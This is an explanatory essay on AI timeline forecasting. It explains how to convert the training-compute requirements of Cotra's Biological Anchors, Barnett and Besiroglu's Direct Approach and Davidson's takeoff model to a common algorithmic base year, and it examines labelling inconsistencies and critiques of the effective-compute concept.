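# Converting estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI to a common algorithmic base year

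## Why an estimate of required compute has a date

Compute-based forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will become capable enough to transform the world economy. The forecaster works out how much computation it would take to train such a system and how much developers will be able to buy in each coming year. The forecast date is the first year in which developers can buy enough.

Three such forecasts appeared between 2020 and 2023. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI), estimated the requirement from the computation involved in brains and their evolution. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, extrapolated from the measured performance of language models. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built an economic model around a similar compute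 requirement. All three give the required computation in FLOP, but their numbers are not directly comparable, because a given number of FLOP achieves more with the training methods of 2023 than with those of 2020, and the forecasters did not all assume the methods of the same year.

### FLOP, training runs and scaling laws

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on real numbers as computers represent them. Here, FLOP is a count of operations, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a measure of speed. A computation of 10^25 FLOP would take about 317 years on one chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s and less than twelve days on ten thousand such chips at full speed, but the number of operations is the same in both cases. Numbers this large are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. For example, 10^25 is two OOM above 10^23, which means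 it is a hundred times as large.

A machine-learning model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers process a body of data and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the data better. GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in training compute, estimates that by 2023 the largest run used on the order of 10^25 FLOP. According to its dashboard, *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

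More computation improves models in a fairly regular way. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, studied models of images, video, paired images and text, and mathematical problems. In all four domains performance improved smoothly with model size and compute, along a power law plus a constant. Researchers call a regularity of this kind a scaling law. Barnett and Besiroglu rely on one that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 for language models:

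```
L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β
```

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the data became. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from training runs; the central values for the exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A run takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so using ten times the parameters and ten times the data requires a hundred times the computation. This reduces the term in N to about 46% of its earlier size and the term in D to about 52%. A forecaster can also choose a loss and use the formula to calculate the computation needed to reach it.

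The abilities in question are far beyond those of any training run used in such a fit. Transformative AI (TAI), the target for Cotra and for Barnett and Besiroglu, is AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Davidson's target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. By "readily" he means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson thinks Cotra's framework can be used to forecast AGI as well as TAI, but converting estimates to a common base year does not remove the difference between the two targets.

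### What stands against the requirement

On one side of each forecast is a compute requirement, the training computation that would suffice for TAI or AGI given the algorithms of a stated year. On the other side is what developers can bring to their largest training run. Davidson writes this as a product, in which "software" means the quality of the training algorithms:

```
effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent
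```

Because the terms multiply, their growth rates in OOM per year add up. Epoch AI uses the same structure in a model that turns the Direct Approach, as Barnett and Besiroglu's method is known, into dates. TAI becomes achievable in year t when

```
A_t × I_t × F_t > T
```

where A_t is the algorithmic improvement so far, I_t is the investment in dollars, F_t is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and T is the requirement. (This A has nothing to do with the constant A in the scaling law.) Nobody knows T, so the model draws it at random from a wide probability distribution, along with the growth rates, and repeats the calculation many times. The probability of TAI by 2050, say, is the share of repetitions in which the product has passed T by then.

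Cotra's report has the same two parts. In its summary of her framework, Epoch AI calls them "2020 training compute requirements" and "affordability of compute", and it puts algorithms, prices and willingness to spend under the second.

Algorithmic progress (A_t in the inequality) is improvement in training methods that reduces the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra's main evidence for it was an experiment by Hernandez and Brown (2020), who retrained a series of image-recognition networks until each matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The best network of 2019 needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet to reach that performance.

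A forecaster can account for a gain like this in either of two ways. One is to reduce the requirement each year and compare it with the supply of physical operations that developers can pay for. The other is to keep the requirement at its original value and multiply the supply by the gain. Dividing T by A_t gives the same inequality as multiplying the supply by A_t, so both methods give the same date, provided that the forecaster counts the gain only once.

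Astral Codex Ten, drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, attributes much of the lateness of Cotra's and Davidson's dates to their assumptions about algorithmic progress. They had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's data gave 200%. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model.

### Effective compute

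Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient. A run of 10^25 FLOP then produces a model as good as one that would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP before. The physical compute, meaning the operations that the chips actually carry out, is still 10^25 FLOP. The effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, counted in the FLOP of the earlier algorithms. Buying three times as many operations and leaving the algorithms alone would have had the same effect:

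| Change | Physical FLOP | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 1 | 10^25 |
| Better algorithms | 10^25 | 3 | 3 × 10^25 |
| More computation | 3 × 10^25 | 1 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Both | 3 × 10^25 | 3 | 9 × 10^25 |

The efficiency column assigns a value of 1 to the algorithms of a chosen year, called the base year. Physical and effective compute are equal by definition in that year, and effective compute exceeds physical compute in later years. In Davidson's example, the base year is 2020, and one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

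Treating better algorithms as interchangeable with more compute in this way is a substantial assumption. Davidson lists it among the limitations of his framework, which assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020 and that algorithmic progress only reduces that amount. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the Biological Anchors report, instead expected a paradigm change that a multiplier could not represent, much as no quantity of 1900 engineering would have produced an aeroplane. Astral Codex Ten finds no such break up to 2026 and concludes that "effective FLOPs" have measured improvement in AI reasonably well. This supports using the multiplier over the range that developers have covered so far, but does not show that it will hold up to the estimated requirements, which lie well above that range.

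### Where the year comes in

An estimate of required compute depends on a year because of how forecasters derive it. Barnett and Besiroglu's estimate is the clearer example. The constants in a scaling law describe models trained in a particular way, and Barnett and Besiroglu note that the law of Hoffmann and colleagues applies only to the model and dataset used in that work. Extending the curve to TAI gives the compute TAI would take if developers kept training models that way, or "with current algorithms", as Barnett and Besiroglu put it. Better methods would give a different curve and a lower estimate.

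The base year is easier to miss in Cotra's estimate because she starts from the brain, whose computation doesn't depend on when the forecaster is writing. The year enters when she converts from brains to machines. She supposes that a transformative model would run on about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in a second. This is one order of magnitude above her central estimate for the brain, an adjustment she based on how sophisticated neural networks seemed as of 2020. Someone making the same judgement in 2010, when networks were cruder, would presumably have made a larger adjustment.

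An estimate of "10^35 FLOP" is incomplete without a base year, just as a coat's price of "40 dollars" is incomplete without the year of the dollars. Inflation makes a dollar buy less over time, but algorithmic progress lets a FLOP achieve more, so the same requirement is a smaller number in a later base year.

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it improves by a factor of 27 from 2020 to 2023. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is then equivalent to about 3.7 × 10^33 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. A reader who saw these two figures in separate reports, without the years, would wrongly conclude that the reports disagreed by almost one and a half orders of magnitude. Conversely, two forecasters who both write "10^35 FLOP", one for 2020 algorithms and the other for 2023 algorithms, seem to agree but differ by a factor of 27. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it takes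 about two years to grow by that factor.

Threefold a year is only one candidate for the rate. It is roughly what Ho and colleagues (2024) found for 2012 to 2023, whereas the analysis in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year for models of 2023 to 2025. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

### The three forecasts

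The Biological Anchors report (Bio Anchors) treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimates the compute needed to train an equivalent. Cotra weighs six hypotheses. The first equates the requirement with the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, and the second with the computation of all nervous systems over evolution. Three others assume a neural network of the present type that runs on roughly as much computation as a brain, and differ in how much experience is needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. The last assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The median estimates all assume 2020 algorithms and range from about 10^28 FLOP for the first hypothesis to about 10^41 for the second. Cotra released the report as a draft, and in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called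 its particular estimates "very much in flux".

Barnett and Besiroglu wanted a method with fewer free choices than Cotra's and a closer tie to measurement. They assume that a model whose output an expert cannot tell from human work must be at least as competent as the humans it imitates. In chess, for example, if a grandmaster would need to see 250 moves on average to recognize a machine, and nearly all games end sooner, then the machine plays at about grandmaster level. For TAI, the relevant output is text about as long as a scientific paper. The scaling law links training compute to loss, and loss determines how much text a judge must read to tell the model from a human, so they can calculate how much compute would make the model indistinguishable over text of that length. They regard the result as a soft upper bound because a model may become competent without becoming indistinguishable.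 For example, a program can play excellent Go in a style that no human would mistake for human play.

Davidson instead asks how many years will pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His simulation of that period takes as an input the compute required for AGI using 2020 algorithms. It then projects growth in spending, hardware and software, with partly automated research speeding up the later stages.

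Arrival dates are a poor guide to whether forecasters agree about the compute required for TAI. The median year for AGI is 2043 in Davidson's forecast and 2053 in Cotra's Bio Anchors, although both use the same distribution of requirements. The ten-year difference comes from Davidson's assumptions about supply, which include higher spending and AI that accelerates its own development, and from his allowance for large amounts of computation to run the finished systems. Comparing the requirements directly avoids this problem, but those figures depend both on how difficult each forecaster thinks TAI is to build and on which year's FLOP the forecaster uses. Converting them all to the algorithms of a single year shows how much of the difference comes from the unit and how much remains.

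## What "FLOP with 2020 algorithms" means

An estimate in 2020 FLOP describes how much computation researchers in 2020 would have had to use to train a transformative model if they had been given an almost unlimited supply of it, along with whatever data and training environments they needed. Cotra allows these researchers about two to five years, a limit that comes from her definition of "technical difficulty". In Davidson's description, they spend this time experimenting with the new quantity of compute and designing a training run.

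The experiment was too expensive for anyone to run. At Cotra's estimate of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, a run of 10^35 FLOP would have cost 10^18 dollars, or ten thousand times the world's annual output. Only the lowest estimates can be checked against real training runs. The most expensive run of 2019 used about 10^23 FLOP and cost roughly a million dollars. Cotra argues that if a few times more compute had been enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have paid for it. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. Above 10^27 FLOP, the estimate depends on the thought experiment, including several details that the definition leaves open.

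### How much the researchers may invent

The researchers could invent new methods in two to five years, and the strict and loose readings differ on whether they may use them. On a strict reading, the researchers may only adapt the methods of 2020 to a much larger run. One defender of Cotra's framework took this view, allowing work that resembles tuning a network's settings but not work that resembles inventing the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. On a looser reading, the researchers may use anything they discover in that time, so the compute requirement is lower.

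The size of the reduction depends on how quickly the researchers make discoveries. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the required compute every two to three years. If the researchers keep pace with the whole field, they would reduce the requirement by a factor of between 1.6 (two years of work, halving every three years) and 5.7 (five years of work, halving every two years). If algorithms instead improve threefold a year, the factor is 9 after two years and 243 after five. The conversion from 2020 to 2023 at that rate is only a factor of 27, so on the looser reading "2020 algorithms" could mean better methods than the field had in 2023.

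A single team might not match the whole field, even with far more compute for experiments than any real team has had. For some innovations, compute was clearly not the obstacle. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues the training innovations in prominent open models such as Llama 3. One is FlashAttention, a 2022 method that lets chips carry out a central step of the transformer more quickly. Developing it took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1% of GPT-3's training run. The imagined team of 2020 would have had enough compute to run those experiments many times over, but it would still have had to think of the method.

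Cotra's usage seems closer to the looser reading. Her genome hypothesis supposes a model with about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome, whereas her neural-network hypotheses suppose about 3 × 10^14. On one interpretation, the genome hypothesis is that researchers in 2020 could have designed such a compact model within two to five years. Cotra is quite sceptical of this, because they would have had to learn how the genome codes for a brain, or find something equally efficient without learning it. But her objection is that the redesign is too hard, which leaves open whether a successful one would count as "2020 algorithms". The answer matters because her median for the genome hypothesis is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, 4.5 OOM below the 10^38 for ordinary networks that need similarly long stretches of experience.

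### Which methods 2020 already contained

Some improvements are hard to date. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been making language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A smaller model trained on more text reaches the same loss with less computation. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Under the loss formula given earlier, with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted (A = 406.4 and B = 410.7), the best split between model size and data reaches GPT-3's loss with about a third of the computation.

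Nobody had published this in 2020, but finding it required no new kind of network, only a series of training runs with different splits. The two to five years are meant for that sort of experiment. It seems reasonable to count the better split as available in 2020, as long as the forecaster does not also count it as progress made after 2020.

For a forecaster who holds performance fixed, allowing the better split lowers the requirement, by a factor of about three at GPT-3's scale. In Cotra's method it can have the opposite effect, because she takes the size of the model from the brain and then works out how much data a model of that size would need:

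```
training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α
```

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. H is the effective horizon, the subjective time that must pass before feedback shows whether a change to the model has helped. K × P^α is the number of data points, each one horizon long. Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 in a worked example. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, these values give about two data points per parameter, whereas the usual rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues is about 20 tokens per parameter. If one token counts as one data point, putting the newer rule into Cotra's formula and changing nothing else raises the compute requirement about ninefold. The extra computation would produce a better model, but her method has no performance target that would let her use a smaller one instead.

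The requirement also depends on whether the researchers have access to the best private methods of 2020 or only to published ones. At threefold progress a year, a private lead of six months would lower the requirement by a factor of 1.7, and a lead of one year by a factor of three. Counting only published methods fits the evidence for conversion better, since Hernandez and Brown measured progress by retraining open-source networks.

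### Fine-tuning, tools and reasoning at run time

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pre-training. They can then fine-tune it on examples of the work they want it to do, connect it to tools such as a search engine, and let it reason at length before it answers. These techniques make the same pre-trained model more capable. If we assume that researchers in 2020 could use them too, they would need less training compute to build transformative AI.

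Cotra does include some later training. In her sketch of how to automate customer-service calls, developers pre-train a model on internet text, fine-tune it on call transcripts and then improve it further with human ratings of its service. In her framework, techniques of this kind can shorten the horizon, H. Training compute is proportional to H, so reducing the horizon from one subjective year to five subjective minutes reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 100,000. Human experts might, for example, judge each step of a long project as the model takes it, so that training does not have to wait for the final result. Developers might also have a model combine many short steps of reasoning into one decision and then train it to imitate that decision directly.

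Cotra thought that researchers were more likely to shorten horizons to a few minutes this way by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, because the techniques would need infrastructure and know-how. She wrote that a more accurate version of her model would make short horizons more probable over time. This is also algorithmic progress, but it changes H, and she did not model it year by year. An estimate that assumes researchers in 2020 had the fine-tuning and reasoning methods of 2026 will therefore be too low for 2020, possibly by several OOM.

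Reasoning at run time also moves some of the computation out of training, since the developer can train a smaller model and use more computation on each answer. Astral Codex Ten connects the spread of this technique around 2024 with a visible bend in the trend for the length of tasks AI systems can complete. But the essay judges the effect too small to matter on the scale of Cotra's estimates, which span more than ten OOM.

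### Data and environments

Neither Cotra nor Davidson accounts for the supply of data. Cotra assumes her imagined researchers have the data and environments they need, and Davidson's model includes software and compute as inputs but not data. Assuming that data is readily available makes the compute requirement lower than it would be for a real team.

For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, the rule in Cotra's worked example gives about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, roughly 2,000 times the number of tokens used to train GPT-3. If the horizon is long, each data point is a long stretch of experience, and ordinary text may not be a substitute. Cotra imagines many copies of an agent competing and cooperating in simulated worlds, in episodes that last several subjective years.

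*A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the assumption, shared by all the biological anchors, that nearly all the computation in training goes into running the model and very little into running its environment. This assumption is safe for text, code and images. But if a simulated world takes as much compute to run as the model, the total requirement doubles, and if it takes ten times as much, the total is eleven times as large.

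A data shortage could have a more drastic effect. In the loss formula, a larger model reduces only the term A / N^α. The term B / D^β stays the same until the researchers find more data, so they cannot reach a target loss below that level with any amount of compute. Without the assumption of free data, the 2020 requirement might therefore not be finite.

### Whether the old methods could have succeeded at all

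Even with unlimited data, the methods of 2020 might have stopped improving before they reached TAI. Cotra guards against this possibility mainly with the evolution hypothesis. She multiplies the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons appeared by an estimated 10^25 FLOP per second for all nervous systems together, treating the average ancestor as something like a nematode worm. The result is 10^41 FLOP, which should be enough even if the researchers' methods were only as efficient as natural selection. Cotra thought it very likely that this hypothesis or one requiring less compute would work with 2020 algorithms, and put about 10% probability on needing more compute than it predicts.

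Jennifer Lin, in *Biological anchors external review*, questions whether evolution provides such an upper bound. Researchers would need to specify a set of architectures that they can search efficiently and that includes one capable of scaling to AGI, and nobody knows how to do that. Even a defender who takes Cotra's estimates seriously doubted that evolving neural networks in simulated animals would clearly succeed at 10^41 FLOP. The same defender thought a complete physical simulation of the Earth would succeed but would need vastly more computation. So although evolution shows that blind search can produce intelligence, it gives no firm upper limit on the compute researchers would need with 2020 methods.

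Yudkowsky criticized the unit by applying it to the past. *Biological Anchors* (2022), an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay that reviews his dispute with Cotra, gives her halving time as two to three years. At the midpoint of that range, algorithms improve about fiftyfold in 14 years. Yudkowsky argued that, by this logic, researchers using methods from before deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, which became dominant in the field in the early 2010s) should have been able to reproduce the results of 2021 with about fifty times the computation. One of his examples was Go with the technology of 2006.

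Other critics added cases that seem just as unlikely. One is a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the 2000s, matching modern image recognition with a reasonable increase in compute. Another is a chatbot in the style of ELIZA, a 1960s program that followed handwritten rules, competing with GPT-3. Such a chatbot has no training run to enlarge, so extra compute would not improve it.

The *Biological Anchors* essay illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict space travel. He notices that the moon travels through space and that ships are getting bigger, so he concludes that ships will travel through space once they are as big as the moon.

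The objection is strong because the usual evidence for algorithmic progress measures how much less computation new methods need to match old performance. A TAI requirement in 2020 FLOP depends on a quantity that is harder to estimate, which is how much computation old methods would need to reach a new level of performance. Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 is the reduction in computation needed to match AlexNet's performance. It does not follow that AlexNet, given 44 times the computation, could match the best 2019 network. Chess illustrates the difference. According to a comparison that came up during the dispute, modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about fifty times less computation than the actual winner, Fritz, but no practical amount of computation would bring 1995 software up to the standard of 2015.

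Cotra's defenders replied that the unit does not depend on any single method working forever. In their account, each method keeps improving over a limited range of compute, beyond which returns diminish steeply. Within the old method's range, a new method may be worth only a modest multiple of extra compute. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving beyond that range. Researchers usually find a successor in time, so the conversion rate between one year's FLOP and another's can follow a smooth trend even though every method eventually reaches diminishing returns.

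This reply works if 2020 FLOP is a unit built up in steps. A forecaster compares how much compute the methods of 2020 and 2022 need for the same result at a scale where both work, does the same for the methods of 2022 and 2024 at a larger scale, and multiplies the two ratios. Economists can similarly link price indices year by year to state the price of a smartphone in 1920 dollars, although nobody could have bought one in 1920.

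The critics had two answers. First, they said that compute and performance may not keep the same relation across very different algorithms. Elo ratings put old and new chess programs on one scale, but no such scale exists for general ability, so nobody can measure how far along it TAI lies. Second, they said that Cotra's requirement itself might be wrong, because she puts most of her probability on the neural-network hypotheses. If the methods of 2020 stop improving before a network reaches the size of a brain, the trained network might not be transformative, and the methods that replace them might need a quite different amount of computation. Converting her requirement at a smooth exchange rate would not correct that error.

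Yudkowsky's argument shows that a forecaster cannot apply a ratio measured at an old level of performance backwards across a change of method, but not that the methods of 2020 would have failed. He expected paradigm shifts to make training less like evolution's blind search and more like a childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can out of its experience. According to the same essay, he therefore thought Cotra's approach was more likely to put AGI too late than too early. No such paradigm shift has happened so far, which favours the defenders.

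The defenders' case is strongest over short intervals. Between 2020 and 2023, the period relevant to comparing these three forecasts, language-model developers kept improving the same family of networks, and a ratio between two transformers is far easier to defend than one between ELIZA and GPT-3. It is much less certain that actual researchers in 2020 would have reached TAI with 10^35 FLOP, but comparing forecasts does not require that claim. If two forecasters extrapolate from similar methods, a common base year can show how much their forecasts differ even if both are wrong.

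Cotra distinguished steady improvement from "breakthrough" progress, which takes the difficulty of training a transformative model from astronomically large or impossible to broadly feasible. No conversion factor can represent such a change of paradigm if the old methods could never have reached the target, because the compute requirement in the earlier base year would be infinite.

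## Finding the base year of each forecast

The base year of a forecast can appear in up to three places. Forecasters often state it next to the number, as in "10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms". It also follows from their evidence, since a requirement extrapolated from 2022 models applies to 2022 methods, even if it is labeled with another year. If they simulate later progress, the base year also appears as the year in which their measure of algorithmic efficiency equals 1, and the simulation counts the supply of compute in that year's FLOP.

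The labelled base year matches the evidence in Cotra's forecast, but the two differ by one or two years in Davidson's model and the Direct Approach. Where they differ, the evidence is the better guide to which year's methods the requirement assumes, while the efficiency formula determines the year from which the simulation counts progress. If a forecaster estimates a requirement for 2020 methods and enters it into a simulation that counts progress only from 2022, the simulation omits two years of improvement and gives a date slightly too late. A requirement for 2023 methods would give a date slightly too early in the same simulation.

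### Biological Anchors

Cotra finished the relevant part of her report in July 2020 and called its result the "2020 training computation requirements". She took the ratio of computation to parameters from the largest networks at the time. She added that a distribution for a later year would put more probability on small amounts of compute, perhaps even amounts below 10^23 FLOP, which she had ruled out for 2020. So the base year is 2020, though her definition also allows for two to five years of research.

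The requirement is harder to state as one number, because Cotra's result is a weighted mixture of her six hypotheses, plus a remainder for the possibility that all of them are too low. The three neural-network hypotheses differ in the effective horizon, which is up to about 17 minutes of subjective time for the short one, about 12 days for the medium one and about 32 years for the long one. The weights below are Cotra's. The medians come from Epoch AI's summary of her framework and differ by up to one order of magnitude from those in her own text.

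| Hypothesis | Median FLOP | Weight | Cumulative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| More than evolution | not estimated | 10% | 100% |

(Epoch AI's summary has the weights for short and long horizons the other way round, at 15% and 20%.)

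The cumulative weight reaches 50% halfway through the medium-horizon hypothesis. If the hypotheses did not overlap, the combined median would be that hypothesis's own median, 3 × 10^34 FLOP. They do overlap, and the lower-compute hypotheses lie closer to it than the higher-compute ones, which raises the combined median a little. A round figure of 10^35 FLOP seems fair, though it is an estimate from the weights, and Cotra does not state it when discussing them.

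Barnett complained in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the post that first set out his Direct Approach, that Cotra's distribution spans more than 20 OOM and so tells the reader relatively little. Her median also depends heavily on her judgement. She put about 80% probability on the long-horizon hypothesis, or one requiring less compute, being enough, but could see how someone else might say one third. That person's median would lie above the long-horizon range, several OOM higher than hers, even with the same base year.

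The weights on the hypotheses also make the distribution specific to its year. Better methods don't change the biological figures, but they change the probability that a given amount of compute is the smallest that would work. Cotra gave the lifetime hypothesis only 5%, partly because the models of 2020 needed far more examples than a person does to learn a comparable task. As methods improve, weight would move from hypotheses that require more compute to those that require less. Dividing the whole distribution by one conversion factor simplifies this shift.

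### Davidson's model and its two labels

Davidson's median requirement for AGI is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. His requirement for AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks is 10^32 FLOP, also with 2020 algorithms. The gap of four orders of magnitude is a ratio, so it stays the same in any base year if both figures are converted by the same factor.

Davidson says that he uses the same distribution as Cotra, which seems inconsistent with his median of 10^36 if hers is near 10^35. The difference in target probably explains the gap. According to a note from the model that Barnett has quoted, the model includes an extra OOM because TAI is a lower bar than full automation, and adding one OOM to 10^35 gives Davidson's figure. On this reading, both medians assume that a transformative model is equally hard to build, and Davidson's is ten times higher because his target is more demanding.

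The base year is less clear outside the report. The model's interactive website, which Epoch AI built, gives the same median of 10^36 FLOP "using 2022 algorithms" and puts the same label on the field where users enter the requirement. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the post announcing the website, also uses "2022 FLOP". But *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's own account of his main conclusions, refers to 2020 algorithms throughout. Davidson usually weights cognitive tasks by their economic value in 2020, but at one point in that post he uses their value in 2022.

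The number is the same under both labels, so nobody converted it. How much this matters depends on how fast algorithms improve:

- If the compute needed halves every 2.5 years, as Davidson assumes, two years bring 0.8 of a halving. That is a factor of 1.7, or 0.24 OOM.
- If it halves every eight months, two years bring three halvings. That is a factor of 8, or 0.9 OOM.

If 10^36 is in 2020 FLOP, the requirement in 2022 FLOP is about 5.7 × 10^35 at the slow rate and 1.25 × 10^35 at the fast one. If 10^36 is already in 2022 FLOP, the requirement in 2020 FLOP is 1.7 × 10^36 at the slow rate and 8 × 10^36 at the fast one. At the fast rate, the choice of base year therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 8, almost as much as the extra OOM for full automation.

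Davidson's arithmetic doesn't show whether his effective FLOP are measured in 2020 FLOP or in FLOP of the year he was writing. He estimates that a model 300 times larger than the best existing one would take 10^27 effective FLOP to train, which puts the best existing model at about 3 × 10^24. He gives the same figure for the FLOP of the largest training run at the time. The two numbers should be equal if the unit is FLOP of the year he was writing. If the unit is 2020 FLOP, the effective figure should be larger, but only by a factor of 1.7 at his slow rate of algorithmic progress, and the numbers are too round to show that difference.

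The origin of the estimate is better evidence. It comes from Cotra's distribution, which she built for 2020 methods, and Davidson gives no sign of having adjusted it to 2022. But the simulation starts in 2022 and measures algorithmic progress from that year. Most likely, a 2020 requirement was entered in a field meant for 2022. For comparing requirements, 10^36 is therefore best read as 2020 FLOP. Reproducing the dates on the website requires treating it as 2022 FLOP, because the software does.

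### How the Direct Approach arrives at a number

Barnett gets from a length of text to a training loss with a result from statistics. The remaining loss, L − E in the scaling law, measures how far the model's text departs from human text (statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The number of tokens that an ideal judge needs in order to notice the departure is inversely proportional to it. A human judge is slower than an ideal one by some factor s. Together these give:

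```
k = s × c / (L − E)
```

Here k is the number of tokens the human judge needs, and c depends on how sure the judge has to be. For a judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence, c is about 1.76.

Epoch AI took its values for k and s from internal polls. Its 80% range for k is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which implies a median of about 21,000. Its median for s is 53, with 70% of the probability between about 10 and 290. Epoch AI calls s perhaps the most subjective of all the parameters, because reliable data do not yet exist on how quickly trained people can spot machine-written text. Barnett suggests estimating s by asking over what length of text Chinchilla, the language model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained in 2022, could reason coherently. By this method, someone who thinks it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post would put s at 10 or more but below 50.

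With the central values, the remaining loss has to fall to about 0.0044. The scaling law reaches this loss with the least compute at about 1.8 × 10^15 parameters and 4.7 × 10^18 tokens. The training compute is six times their product, or 5 × 10^34 FLOP. (This uses Epoch AI's listed value of 306 for the constant A. With the 406.4 used earlier for GPT-3, the result is about 10^35 FLOP.) One critic of the method read the peak of Epoch AI's chart of the distribution of requirements as about 10^35 FLOP, which fits this calculation.

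The result is extremely sensitive to k and s because, with these exponents, compute has to grow by 6.5 OOM to reduce the remaining loss tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that the average scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long. Using that length for k instead of 21,000 would lower the requirement from 5 × 10^34 to about 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI's uncertainty about k and s alone gives the requirement a standard deviation of about 7 OOM, before any adjustment for the fact that TAI has not yet arrived. The law may also not apply to scientific reasoning, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to internet text.

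### From an upper bound to a central estimate

Because Barnett and Besiroglu's method gives an upper bound, 5 × 10^34 FLOP is not their estimate of what TAI will take. Epoch AI thinks the bound is probably no more than a few OOM too high, provided that models of the present type remain dominant. Since July 2023 its forecasting model has therefore scaled the distribution by 5/7 around 10^25 FLOP. For a requirement of 10^x FLOP, the new exponent is:

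```
25 + (5/7) × (x − 25)
```

The scaling leaves a requirement of 10^25 FLOP unchanged and reduces larger requirements by progressively more. For example, 10^30 falls by 1.4 OOM and 10^40 by 4.3. The central value of 5 × 10^34 becomes about 8 × 10^31, or roughly 10^32 FLOP. The scaling also reduces the standard deviation from 7 OOM to about 5.

The fraction 5/7 is a judgement. It lowers the central value by a little under 3 OOM, which is consistent with "a few", but 4/7 or 6/7 would be about as defensible and would put the central value near 3 × 10^30 or 2 × 10^33, respectively. Anyone making a comparison has to specify whether they are using the original bound or the rescaled figure, because the difference between them is larger than most base-year conversions between 2020 and 2023.

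### 2022 or 2023

In a footnote, Epoch AI describes these requirements as the FLOP needed "with 2023 algorithms". But the scaling law describes models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained by 2022, and Barnett specified 2022 algorithms when he first presented the method. At the time, he put his central estimate between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP, with 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound.

The formulas in Epoch AI's forecasting model also point to 2022. Leaving aside a cap on total progress, algorithmic efficiency in year t is:

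```
A_t = 10^((t − 2022) × r)
```

where r is the rate of progress in OOM per year. In 2022 the exponent is zero and efficiency equals 1. By 2023 it has already risen, by a factor of about 2.3 at the model's central rate. If the requirement really were in 2023 FLOP, the simulation would overstate the supply by that factor in every year until progress neared the cap.

In the text, Epoch AI defines the cap as the greatest possible improvement relative to 2023, but in the formula it applies the cap to a quantity that starts from 2022. The investment figures have the same inconsistency, since a variable with the subscript 2022 stands for the most a developer could spend on a training run in 2023. Epoch AI seems to have written the simulation with 2022 as its starting year and the explanation from the standpoint of 2023, when it published the forecast.

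The most reasonable base year for the unscaled bound is therefore 2022. Moving the base year by one year changes the converted estimate by 0.12 orders of magnitude if the compute needed halves every 2.5 years, and by 0.45 if it halves every eight months.

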